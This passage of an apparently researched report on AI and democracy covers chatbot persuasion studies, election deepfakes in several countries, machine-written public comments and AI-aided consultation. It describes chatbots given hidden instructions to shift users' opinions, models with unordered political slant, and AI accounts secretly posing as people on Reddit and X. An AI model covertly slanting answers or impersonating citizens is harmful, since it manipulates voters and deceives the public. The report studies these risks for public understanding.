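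Timing explains part of the tenfold difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. If a third of that effect remained after a month, as in the American candidate experiment, it would be 0.12 standard deviations, still more than three times the effect of the hidden arguments.

The researchers also found on the same service that hidden instructions can shift users' opinions when the subject comes up. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media and gave some of them a chatbot instructed to present it positively. Those participants' opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

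Users rarely ask chatbots about elections. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote. But even a small share of conversations can reach many people, since someone who starts four conversations a day and discusses the election in 0.5% of them does so about once every 50 days. A company that wanted to influence voters could do more by slanting its chatbot's answers to election questions than by bringing up politics in other conversations.

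### What a real campaign would change

Nearly all these experiments paid people to focus on a political argument. In a real campaign, people could close the chat window, and those most willing to talk about politics tend to have the firmest opinions. Participants in the candidate experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia (2025)), which may have made them more sceptical than people who ask a familiar assistant for help.

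In a real campaign, opponents could also use chatbots, which would partly offset each other's effects. If both American candidates had used these chatbots on equal numbers of each other's voters, Trump voters would have moved 3.9 points towards Harris and Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, for an average shift of 1.2 points towards Harris. Voters who talked to both chatbots might have moved even less. Chatbots would change elections most where one side had much better technology, more money or control of the assistant that voters already used.

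### Political slant that nobody ordered

A chatbot can influence voters even if nobody has told it to. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had more than 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to political questions. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers asked the models to be neutral, participants found the answers less slanted.

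*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a slant affects voters. In the experiment, 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with one of three models not instructed to favour either side. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The models may have swayed them by leaving out arguments or describing one candidate's policies more favourably, which is harder to notice than an open appeal.

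The size of the slant depends on how researchers measure it. Many early studies gave models multiple-choice political questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models often gave different answers when they could respond freely, as they do with real users. Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, so the findings show that widely used assistants can have a slant but don't establish which way the assistants of late 2026 lean.

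In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Suspicion therefore gives voters some protection from manipulation, but it also makes them harder to correct when they are wrong. Regular independent tests of how assistants answer political questions would help voters decide when to be suspicious. The tests could also reveal that a company had secretly changed its chatbot's instructions, because the change would have to appear in the chatbot's answers.

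### Persuasion by AGI

AGI would probably increase the number of opportunities for persuasion more than the effect of each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that a hundred times as much computing power would add only about three points to a model's effect. Better training could add more, though, and AGI might find methods that nobody has tried. The users in the eight-week experiment could avoid the subject of basic income by talking about something else. Someone whose AI assistant chose their news, summarised their messages and advised them on work and money would find politics much harder to avoid. The assistant could influence them by leaving things out, without making an argument they could recognise and reject.

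## AI-made fakes and wrong answers in elections since 2024

Before the 2024 US presidential election, experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and invented evidence of fraud (The Fulcrum, *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats*, 2026). Fakes circulated in many countries that year, but nobody has shown that any of them changed a national result, and some scholars now call the fears "overblown", according to George and Klaus (2026) in the Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy*. Two cases from 2024 appear in most accounts of the danger, a robocall in New Hampshire and an annulled election in Romania. The robocall was a deepfake but reached few people, while AI's role in Romania is much less clear than those accounts usually make it seem.

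### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. It told them to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, reconstructs the operation from emails and payment records.

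Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey", a word Biden is known for. At 8:57 on a Saturday morning he emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician, who used voice-cloning software from the company ElevenLabs. By 10:13 Kramer had two versions of the recording, for which he paid $150. He then made the calls appear to come from a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, because people are more likely to answer a local number.

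*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, says the call reached an estimated 25,000 voters. But that is roughly the number of calls Kramer asked for. The calling company placed 9,581, and some of those will have gone to answering machines or unanswered. Biden won the primary easily, even though supporters had to write in his name. No one has measured whether the call kept anyone from voting.

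The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or about $626 a call. The fine was for falsifying the caller ID, so the same rule would have applied if a human impressionist had recorded the message. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved its date.

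That November a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refused to pay either the voters or the FCC. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The League of Women Voters, which helped bring the case, says Lingo and two other companies also settled with the voters. The companies were easier to hold to account than the man who planned the calls because they had businesses to protect.

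### What AI did in Romania

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, was polling below 1% four weeks before the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. He came first with almost 23%, after campaigning almost entirely online. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the result, citing undeclared campaign money and the "non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence", in the words of the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025).

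The court objected that one candidate's hidden use of technology had put the others at a disadvantage, but it did not name a deepfake. VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, describes a campaign that depended mostly on people. Organisers on Telegram and Discord gave volunteers videos to post and told them to edit each one slightly so that TikTok would treat it as original. More than 100 influencers took money to describe their ideal president without naming anyone. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. One supporter also gave at least $381,000 to influencers who openly backed Georgescu.

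All this activity was meant to fool TikTok's recommendation system, which is AI in the broad sense because it learns from users' behaviour what to show them. AI spread the material, but people seem to have done much of the work of making it. In September 2025, however, the prosecutor general said that much of the online promotion had been AI-generated, according to Romania Insider's *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial* (2025). Prosecutors also described more than 20,000 TikTok accounts that produced over 2.1 million comments, as VSquare reports. Software could have written those comments, but their number doesn't prove that it did.

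Romanian intelligence counted about 25,000 accounts in the network. TikTok, however, told the authorities it had found no evidence of such a network, according to a US congressional report described in bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*. TikTok did find another network of about 27,000 fake accounts, which mainly promoted a different party and, to a lesser extent, Georgescu. The European Union's inquiry into TikTok was still open in January 2026, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

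The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, did not judge the Romanian ruling itself, which cancelled about nine million votes. It thinks that a court need not prove that irregularities changed a result, but that a court acting on its own initiative, as Romania's did, must show its evidence and explain why the irregularities may have changed the result. This is hard with online influence because officials can't count the people who changed their minds after repeatedly seeing a name under videos, as they could count lost ballots. VIGINUM also points out that widespread online visibility isn't enough to explain a vote. The evidence for hidden payments is considerably better than the evidence that AI-made content influenced voters.

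### How many of the fakes deceived anyone?

Individual cases become famous because they are alarming, so counts are more informative. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined all 78 cases in Wired magazine's database of AI use in elections. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI-made newsreaders to avoid arrest. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor, an impressionist or a photo editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

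Other counts also found few AI fakes. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute identified 16 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during Britain's 2024 general election, and 11 during that year's European Parliament and French elections. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, found that false claims about the US election used "cheap fakes", such as real photographs with wrong captions, about seven times as often as AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election and political misinformation that its fact-checkers rated in 2024.

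These figures miss anything nobody noticed, particularly in private messages, and Meta had an interest in a low number. The price comparison is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only one fake. A campaign can afford $300 for an impressionist, but a thousand recordings, each naming a different town and polling station, would cost $300,000 by the same method and almost nothing with AI. Nobody appears to have done this in 2024, which suggests that the cost of making fakes was not what stopped people.

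### Fakes in the 2026 midterms

By 2026, campaigns were the most visible makers of AI fakes. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified at least 164 political ads made or altered with AI by 4 September, backed by just under $80 million in spending, up from 33 ads and about $20 million in May. Republican candidates and their allies sponsored 80% of the 164 ads, while Democratic candidates and their allies sponsored 11%. Spending passed $137 million in October, according to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026). That is a little over 1% of all political ad spending that year, though the Wesleyan Media Project could count only ads with confirmed AI use.

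Many of these ads showed opponents in invented scenes. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) lists defaced Bibles, expensive dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. In Texas, a group called Citizens for Sanity released six ads that used AI-made content to mock James Talarico. PolitiFact describes one in which a lifelike Talarico talks about reckoning with his "whiteness" while a woman hurries three children past him. Most viewers would probably see that as mockery. A realistic clip of a candidate saying something only slightly more extreme than his real views would be harder to recognise as fake and might do more damage.

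Talarico won, but his win is little evidence of whether the ads worked, because many other Democrats also won and the national swing could have hidden a small effect. In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the ads' effect on the election was still unknown, and no good measurement has appeared since.

In Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, AI was used differently, to write articles and social media posts. According to EDMO (2025), a European network of fact-checkers, the security service asked for websites that spread leaked emails and AI-written articles to be blocked, but many blocked sites soon returned under new addresses. An undercover BBC reporter joined a Russian-funded network that paid Moldovans to post against the government and taught them to write with ChatGPT. The organisers warned against using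 too much AI because the posts had to look natural. The network's 90 TikTok accounts had drawn 23 million views in a country of 2.4 million people, but the pro-European governing party kept its majority.

### Asking a chatbot about the election

Chatbots can also mislead voters by answering their questions incorrectly. In early 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a group of journalists and researchers, had election officials and other experts rate five models' answers to questions that voters might ask. The raters judged about half the answers inaccurate. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a later audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton. It found that by the midterms, chatbots and Google's AI summaries correctly answered about 92 to 95% of questions about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.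 The two audits used different questions and scoring methods, so they cannot give an exact rate of improvement, but the improvement is probably large.

An error rate of 5 to 8% still matters for voting rules, because someone who is given the wrong deadline can miss the chance to vote. In a Pew Research Center survey, 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, which amounts to more than 20 million people. If each had asked one question about how to vote, between one and two million would have received a wrong answer. The number of people misled was probably lower, since many will have asked about candidates instead and some will have checked the answer elsewhere.

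Advice on whom to vote for is harder to get right. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots invented voter profiles, each built to match a particular party. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first, although most profiles matched other parties. They would often have recommended the wrong party to a centrist voter. Such requests seem uncommon, however. Bode and Groome report that users in two large collections of chatbot conversations asked for political facts much more often than for judgements.

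The Brennan Center, a research institute on democracy and law, tested six chatbots on false claims between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about rigged voting machines and mass fraud. But *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a suspicious clip is real can therefore become more confident in a wrong answer.

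### Harm without a successful fake

Once people know that fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as one. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally, which thousands of people had attended. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the tactic on more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend*. Politicians who called a true scandal misinformation kept more support when the evidence was a written report, but the claim mostly failed against video. The experiments are good evidence, but the researchers ran them before AI video became realistic, so the claim may work better against video now.

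It is harder to show that AI has reduced trust. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed about 2,000 British adults versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The fake rarely convinced people, but it left many uncertain, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. The experiment measured a reaction to one video, not a lasting change in trust. Polls mostly record expectations. In March 2026, for example, 85% of Americans thought AI content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Trust in the news was declining long before deepfakes, so there is no reliable estimate of how much AI has contributed to the decline.

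Coordinated AI accounts could make a view look more widely held than it is. People judge what is normal partly by what others appear to think, which is why Georgescu's supporters filled other people's comment sections. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder and colleagues describe how AI agents could pose as members of the public, with lasting identities and memories of earlier conversations. The agents could test which messages work and adjust them without waiting for instructions. Unlike older bots, they would not have to post the same text repeatedly, and looking for repeated text is one of the main ways platforms find such networks.

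In 2024, researchers at Clemson University found at least 686 accounts on X that had used language models to write more than 130,000 political replies. The next year, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments over several months, and users learned of it only when the researchers told the moderators. The Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 placed almost 100 articles by seven invented journalists in real news outlets, but its AI-written comments on social media drew little attention, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). There is strong evidence that AI accounts can pass as people, but hardly any that they have shifted opinion in an election.

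### Laws, labels and preparation

*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) reports that by June 2026 more than 30 American states had laws on AI-made media that applied to political advertising, most often requiring a label. There is still no federal rule. The share of known AI ads with a disclaimer fell from 48% in May to 31% in September. Ads with a disclaimer are the easiest to identify as AI-made, so the share among all AI ads was probably lower. Enforcement tends to come late. OPB (2026) reports that Oregon was still investigating a Republican congressional candidate's AI videos in July, after he lost his primary in May.

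Stricter laws have done badly in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two Californian laws. One banned deceptive AI content about candidates near an election. The judge found that it restricted too much protected speech, including satire. The other required large platforms to block or label such content, which conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Minnesota's ban survived an early challenge only because an appeals court found that the ban didn't threaten one plaintiff's labelled parodies and that the other plaintiff had waited too long to sue. Fines for false caller ID have a firmer legal basis because they don't depend on whether a political message is true.

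Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people were less inclined to believe headlines labeled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Labeling everything made with AI would therefore also discredit honest uses, such as a translated speech. Platforms also often fail to apply their own labels. In 2025 Indicator, a publication on digital deception, posted more than 500 AI-made images and videos on major platforms, and only about 30% were labeled.

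Election officials have less control over what circulates, but they can tell voters beforehand how voting works. Carey and colleagues tested this in the United States and Brazil in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (2025). Explaining security measures in advance increased confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud, and so did corrections from people whom sceptical voters would expect to argue the opposite. The evidence for these methods is stronger than the evidence for most labels, but the work requires staff and money. According to Bode and Groome, many American officials lack the skills or time to use AI tools and have little contact with the companies that make them.

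### Why some electorates coped better

Three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She denied it at once, the national broadcaster disowned the bulletin, and she won with 63% of the vote. The lie was easy to disprove because Connolly could say she was still running. A fake of a private conversation would have been harder to disprove, since a politician who really had said something damaging would also deny it.

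Ireland also had a broadcaster that most people trust. *Resilience to Online Disinformation* (Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst, 2020) compared 18 Western democracies and linked resilience to strong public media, trust in news and low polarisation. It found that countries relying heavily on social media for news were more vulnerable. Romania, where TikTok has almost 9 million users among 19 million people, fits the pattern. When Taiwan's election of January 2024 attracted false claims of fraud, fact-checkers could point to a process that many voters had seen for themselves, because officials count paper ballots aloud in front of the public. These comparisons cannot separate one cause from another, but all the advantages they identify existed before the fakes appeared.

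Large deceptions usually need many people, as illegal orders do, and any of those people might talk. After the Romanian vote, some of the influencers admitted that they had been paid, and a reporter was able to join the Moldovan network because it was recruiting. AGI would weaken this protection, because a system could write the posts, run the accounts and answer the fact-checkers without hiring anyone. Investigators would then have to rely on payments and technical traces, and voters would have to rely on sources they already had reason to trust.

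## Public consultation with machine-written comments and machine-aided debate

Between elections, citizens can write to their representatives, comment on draft rules or join a public consultation. AI could make these channels useless by filling them with messages from people who do not exist, but it could also help officials understand what thousands of real people want.

### Letters to legislators

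In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators would answer machine-written letters, as they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, learned from these letters and wrote more. The researchers then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, and counted the replies.

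The response rate was only about two percentage points lower for the AI letters. It was almost the same on gun control and health care, and slightly higher for the AI letters on education, though that could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, it was about four points lower for the AI letters. Some of them contained mistakes that suggested a machine had written them, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father. Models in 2026 rarely make that kind of mistake, so the difference would probably be smaller now.

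A reply doesn't prove influence, since an office can send a standard answer without considering the letter. The students were not constituents of most of these legislators either, so the experiment compared two kinds of misleading letter, and the offices had trouble recognising both. AI adds scale, since one person can use it to produce thousands of different letters in an afternoon.

### Comments on draft rules

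American agencies must publish most new rules in draft and let anyone comment. People flooded this process before language models were good enough to help. In 2017 the FCC received 21.7 million comments on its plan to change the net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. An organised campaign against the rules generated more than 8 million of them, and one college student who supported the rules used a script to send about 7 million. The manipulation was easy to detect because only 6% of the comments were unique.

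Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used the language model GPT-2 to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance for people with low incomes. He submitted 1,001 of them to a federal website, and they made up more than half of all comments on the proposal. People he tested could not tell them from real ones. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

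Weiss was demonstrating a weakness, but a real campaign targeted the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles region when it was considering rules in June 2025 to reduce the use of gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, a platform that offers AI-written advocacy messages. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that staff had contacted a small sample of the senders and that at least three denied writing to the agency. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Three denials are too few to estimate how many emails were fake, and the board members may have had other reasons for their votes.

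Federal agencies have to answer significant arguments in public comments, however few people make them. They are not supposed to count comments like votes, so a million copies of one complaint should matter no more than a single copy. But AI can also produce thousands of different technical objections, and officials have to check each one, as election officials do with mass challenges to voter registrations.

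### What a letter used to reveal

Legislators read letters partly to find out who cares about an issue. *How AI Threatens Democracy* (Kreps and Kriner, 2023) points out that most citizens know little about any given policy, so politicians have good reason to respond most to people with strong views. Letters have helped identify those people because they take effort to write.

Suppose that 1,000 people in a district care strongly about a bill and 50,000 care slightly. If a letter takes an hour to write, perhaps 20% of the first group and 0.1% of the second will send one. The legislator receives 250 letters, and 80% of them come from people who care strongly. If AI cuts the hour to a minute, perhaps 60% of the first group and 10% of the second will send one. The legislator now receives 5,600 genuine letters, but only 11% come from people who care strongly, so a letter is much weaker evidence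 that its sender does.

But effort was never a fair measure of how much people cared. An hour of writing is harder to spare for a nurse on double shifts than for a retired lawyer, whose letter will probably also be better. Serge Sharoff notes that democratic debate often favours people who already know the right vocabulary and forms of argument (chapter summarised by Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026, in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*). AI can help others turn their experience into an argument that officials will recognise. An office that discarded every AI-assisted letter would exclude some of the people who have always struggled most to be heard.

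### Ballot initiatives

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman extends the argument about cost to ballot initiatives, which let citizens propose a law and put it to a popular vote. He regards them as a safety valve for voters whose representatives ignore them. AI could draft the legal text, find likely supporters, direct the volunteers who collect signatures and write a separate appeal to each voter. In his fictional example, set in 2029, an AI system with hidden funders does in days what once took activists years. Its proposal for the mass deportation of undocumented migrants passes with 58% of the vote and causes a constitutional crisis.

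Signatures are harder to fake than letters because officials check them against the voter roll. California requires about 547,000 valid signatures for an ordinary law, and sponsors usually pay collectors millions of dollars to get them. AI can suggest where collectors should work, but people still have to gather the signatures in person. AI would save sponsors much more in places where people can sign online.

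Altman's proposed safeguards include watermarks on AI content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits of algorithms. These would help against deception, but a rich group could still use AI openly to rush a measure onto the ballot. A longer wait between the last signature and the vote would address this rush more directly, though it would also delay urgent, popular initiatives.

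### How the Habermas Machine works

AI can also help people find out what they agree on. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from reasoned public debate. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported the results in *Science* in 2024. The system works with small groups, typically of five people:

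1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several statements that might represent the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and shows the group the winning draft.
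5. Each person writes a criticism of the winner. The language model uses the criticisms to draft new versions, and the system ranks those in the same way.
6. The group members judge the revised statement.

The fourth step favours compromise because it compares the drafts in pairs. Suppose two of five people rank three drafts A, B, C; two rank them C, B, A; and one ranks them B, A, C. Only one person ranks B first, but B wins because three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C.

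The research involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one experiment, a member of each group also wrote statements for the group, and the other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Groups were less divided after using the machine. The revised statements also gave critics in the minority more weight than their share of the group. An online citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, showed similar benefits.

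A preference of 56% to 44% is fairly modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the machine is better than a professional mediator. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if everyone in a group believes the same false claim about immigration, it can turn that claim into a clear and popular statement. The members never talk to one another, which avoids shouting but also means that nobody has to explain a view to someone it would harm.

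The main advantage of using software is that it could work with thousands of groups at a time, while a skilled mediator can work with only one. But after each group agrees on a paragraph, somebody still has to choose between the different groups' paragraphs and then pay for whatever the groups ask for.

### Engaged California

California has tried to build a consultation that leads to action. Its programme, Engaged California, began in February 2025 by asking survivors of the Los Angeles wildfires what they needed. The Governor of California (2025) reported in July that nearly 8,000 people had signed up. Marino and Weinberg later reported that more than 900 took part. Marino runs the state office in charge of the programme, so he has no obvious reason to understate participation.

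Residents sent in 1,289 comments. Experts and generative AI turned these into 19 policy options, which residents then discussed and voted on. Burying power lines had the most support, averaging 92%, according to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*. Participants cast 3,977 votes, an average of only about 209 per option.

The state lists many actions as responses to this plan, but not all of them can have resulted from it. In March 2025, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up the burying of power lines when residents were only beginning to comment. In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* (Weinberg, 2025), one of the programme's partners praises how quickly it reached survivors and how politely they debated, but he thinks short written exchanges are generally not enough to settle difficult trade-offs.

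After a second round with state employees, the programme asked all Californians in May 2026 how AI was affecting their work. According to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*, staff could ask a language model questions about the comments, such as which themes were emerging, and AI also sorted and summarised them for the final report. The state published the raw data, so outsiders can check whether the summary left something out.

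In the second phase, smaller groups met online to discuss possible policies. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) promised that these groups would reflect the state's workforce. But the Office of Data and Innovation planned to invite only participants from the first phase, who had volunteered. Engaged California reports 2,706 participants in total, or about one in 11,000 of the state's adults.

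The results came out on 13 October. Participants most wanted the state to hold AI companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for where and how people can use AI safely. Newsom's office said the recommendations would help guide policy (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026). Newsom had already signed laws that limit how employers can use AI to dismiss or monitor workers (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026). Officials may have seen early results before then, but pressure from unions is a simpler explanation for those laws.

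### The law that makes it permanent

On 19 September 2026 Newsom signed AB 2103, which makes the programme permanent from January 2027, the month he leaves office. Without the law, a new governor could have ended it at will. The original bill would have let the head of the state's data office choose the topics, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee wanted the legislature to have a say. No opponents had registered by the committee's April hearing, and TechNet, a technology industry lobby group, supported the bill.

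The final text, published in GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026), lets the leader of either legislative chamber or the governor's Secretary of Government Operations choose a topic. Outside organisations that help fund the programme may not choose topics or take part in the debate. Every year the state must report whether it carried out earlier recommendations and whether they solved the problem.

These reports could embarrass a government that ignored the results, but the law does not require any agency to adopt a recommendation or explain why it rejected one. It also does not guarantee that consultations will take place. Outside a declared emergency, each one needs money from the legislature or another part of the state government.

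### AI agents that speak for citizens

Few people have time to join even one consultation, and a government may run hundreds. An AI agent could read a 300-page transport plan for a shift worker, tell her which bus route would disappear and send in her objection. It could also help tenants with the same complaint find one another and argue as a group. People already let parties, unions and lawyers speak for them, so delegating this work to an AI agent is not inherently undemocratic.

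In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested how people feel about such agents. They asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Participants either took part directly in a discussion with AI agents, let an agent interview them and then speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part directly, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single AI. They considered being represented by an agent about as fair as taking part directly, though one participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

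The other members of each discussion were AI agents playing invented people, so the experiment did not compare agents with a debate among humans. When the researchers asked about that choice, opinion was evenly split.

In nearly 6,000 further discussions between agents, the researchers varied the agents' instructions. An agent had more influence on the budget if it was told to write more or cooperate less, or if it spoke later. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the four other models, and Mistral Large had the least. Arguing logically instead of telling personal stories made no clear difference. In a real consultation, people who could afford a better model or knew to tell their agent to cooperate less might get more of what they wanted. If everyone told their agent to cooperate less, the advantage of doing so would disappear, and the agents might not reach a compromise.

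Even if AI agents represented people fairly and accurately, much of what makes participation valuable could be lost. When a landlord and a tenant argue about rent control in the same room, each may learn something that changes what they want, and the landlord has to face someone the policy would affect. If their agents negotiate instead, they get a result without meeting or learning from each other. A council could also claim to have included a minority when no councillor had spoken to anyone from it. And people who lose need to see how the decision was made, which is much easier with a show of hands than with a million conversations between language models.

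People can still learn from a debate in which an agent speaks for them. In Anthis and colleagues' study, participants changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points on average after an agent represented them, compared with 15.4 points after they took part directly. But they were paid to follow the debate as it happened, and someone whose agent joined 200 consultations a year would not follow most of them. Agents seem most useful for telling people which decisions deserve their attention and helping them prepare, and least suitable for making the final choice.

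### Who joins, who asks and who must answer

Two citizens' assemblies that used no AI suggest that software may matter less than how the government responds to the recommendations. In Ireland, 99 randomly selected citizens considered the country's abortion ban in 2016 and 2017 and recommended lifting it. Parliament had required the government to respond to each recommendation. A referendum followed, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. In France, 150 randomly selected citizens spent months on climate policy, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". He then rejected some, and the government weakened others. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

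Both assemblies had time, expert advice and a fairly representative membership. A better summary of the French members' views would not have helped them, because Macron knew what they wanted. The comparison is imperfect because Ireland's assembly answered a narrower question and the Irish constitution required a referendum for the change it recommended. Still, it suggests that obliging a government to respond can do more for participants than recording their opinions more accurately.

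The person who writes the question also has great influence. If a council asks residents how to make a data centre quieter, AI can accurately summarise 10,000 answers without recording that most respondents did not want a data centre. Engaged California's first round partly avoided this problem by letting residents propose needs before anyone wrote the options. Under the new law, officials choose the topic, which must be one they can reasonably act on. That makes the results easier to use but lets officials avoid topics they don't want public input on.

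### Ways to deal with flooding

No single remedy protects a consultation from false or mass-produced comments without a cost to genuine participants:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Comments under invented names | They deter people without documents and people who fear their employer or the government |
| One comment per person | One person sending thousands | It needs identity checks, and a campaign can still write one comment for each supporter |
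| Software that detects AI text | Crude automated campaigns | It also catches real people who used AI for help |
| Judging arguments without counting comments | Influence through repetition | Officials learn less about how many people care |
| Random selection | Influence through volume | It is slow and expensive, and most people get no say |

Software that detects AI-written comments would be less reliable in practice than its reported accuracy suggests. Kreps and Kriner cite accuracy rates of close to 90%. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them written by AI, and its software is right 90% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 900 AI comments and 900 human ones, so half of the flagged comments would be from people. Newer models may also be harder to detect than those in the studies.

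Random selection is the strongest protection, because a thousand fake letters don't improve anyone's chance of an invitation. But it doesn't produce a perfect cross-section of the public. If 10,000 people are invited and 500 accept, organisers can choose 100 who match the population in age, income and region, but all 100 will be people who were willing to come. Payment and childcare bring in more of the people who would otherwise decline. California could not pay participants directly in its first round, and Weinberg recommends finding outside partners to pay them.

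Agencies can use different methods for different purposes. They could accept anonymous comments for the evidence in them, since a leaked safety record is equally useful whoever sends it, but count opinions only from people whose identity they have checked. When they need to know what the public would think after hearing the arguments, they could pay a randomly selected group to discuss them.

With AGI, anyone could submit a comment as good as the best lawyer's, and governments could use AGI to read them all. An agency might no longer need written comments to learn what people want, because it could ask millions of citizens' personal AI agents and have an answer within minutes. Governments would then find it hard to justify ignoring public opinion by saying they didn't know what it was. But even a government that understood its citizens perfectly would need a reason to do what they asked,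 such as the risk of losing an election or a need for their work.

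## Why governments extended the vote

In 1830 at most 3% of England's population could vote for Parliament, but by 1928 almost every British adult could. Politicians already in power made this change through a series of reforms, without a revolution, even though the new voters might tax the rich. If those politicians extended the vote because they needed or feared the rest of the population, AI could remove their successors' reason for sharing power.

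### When revolt pays

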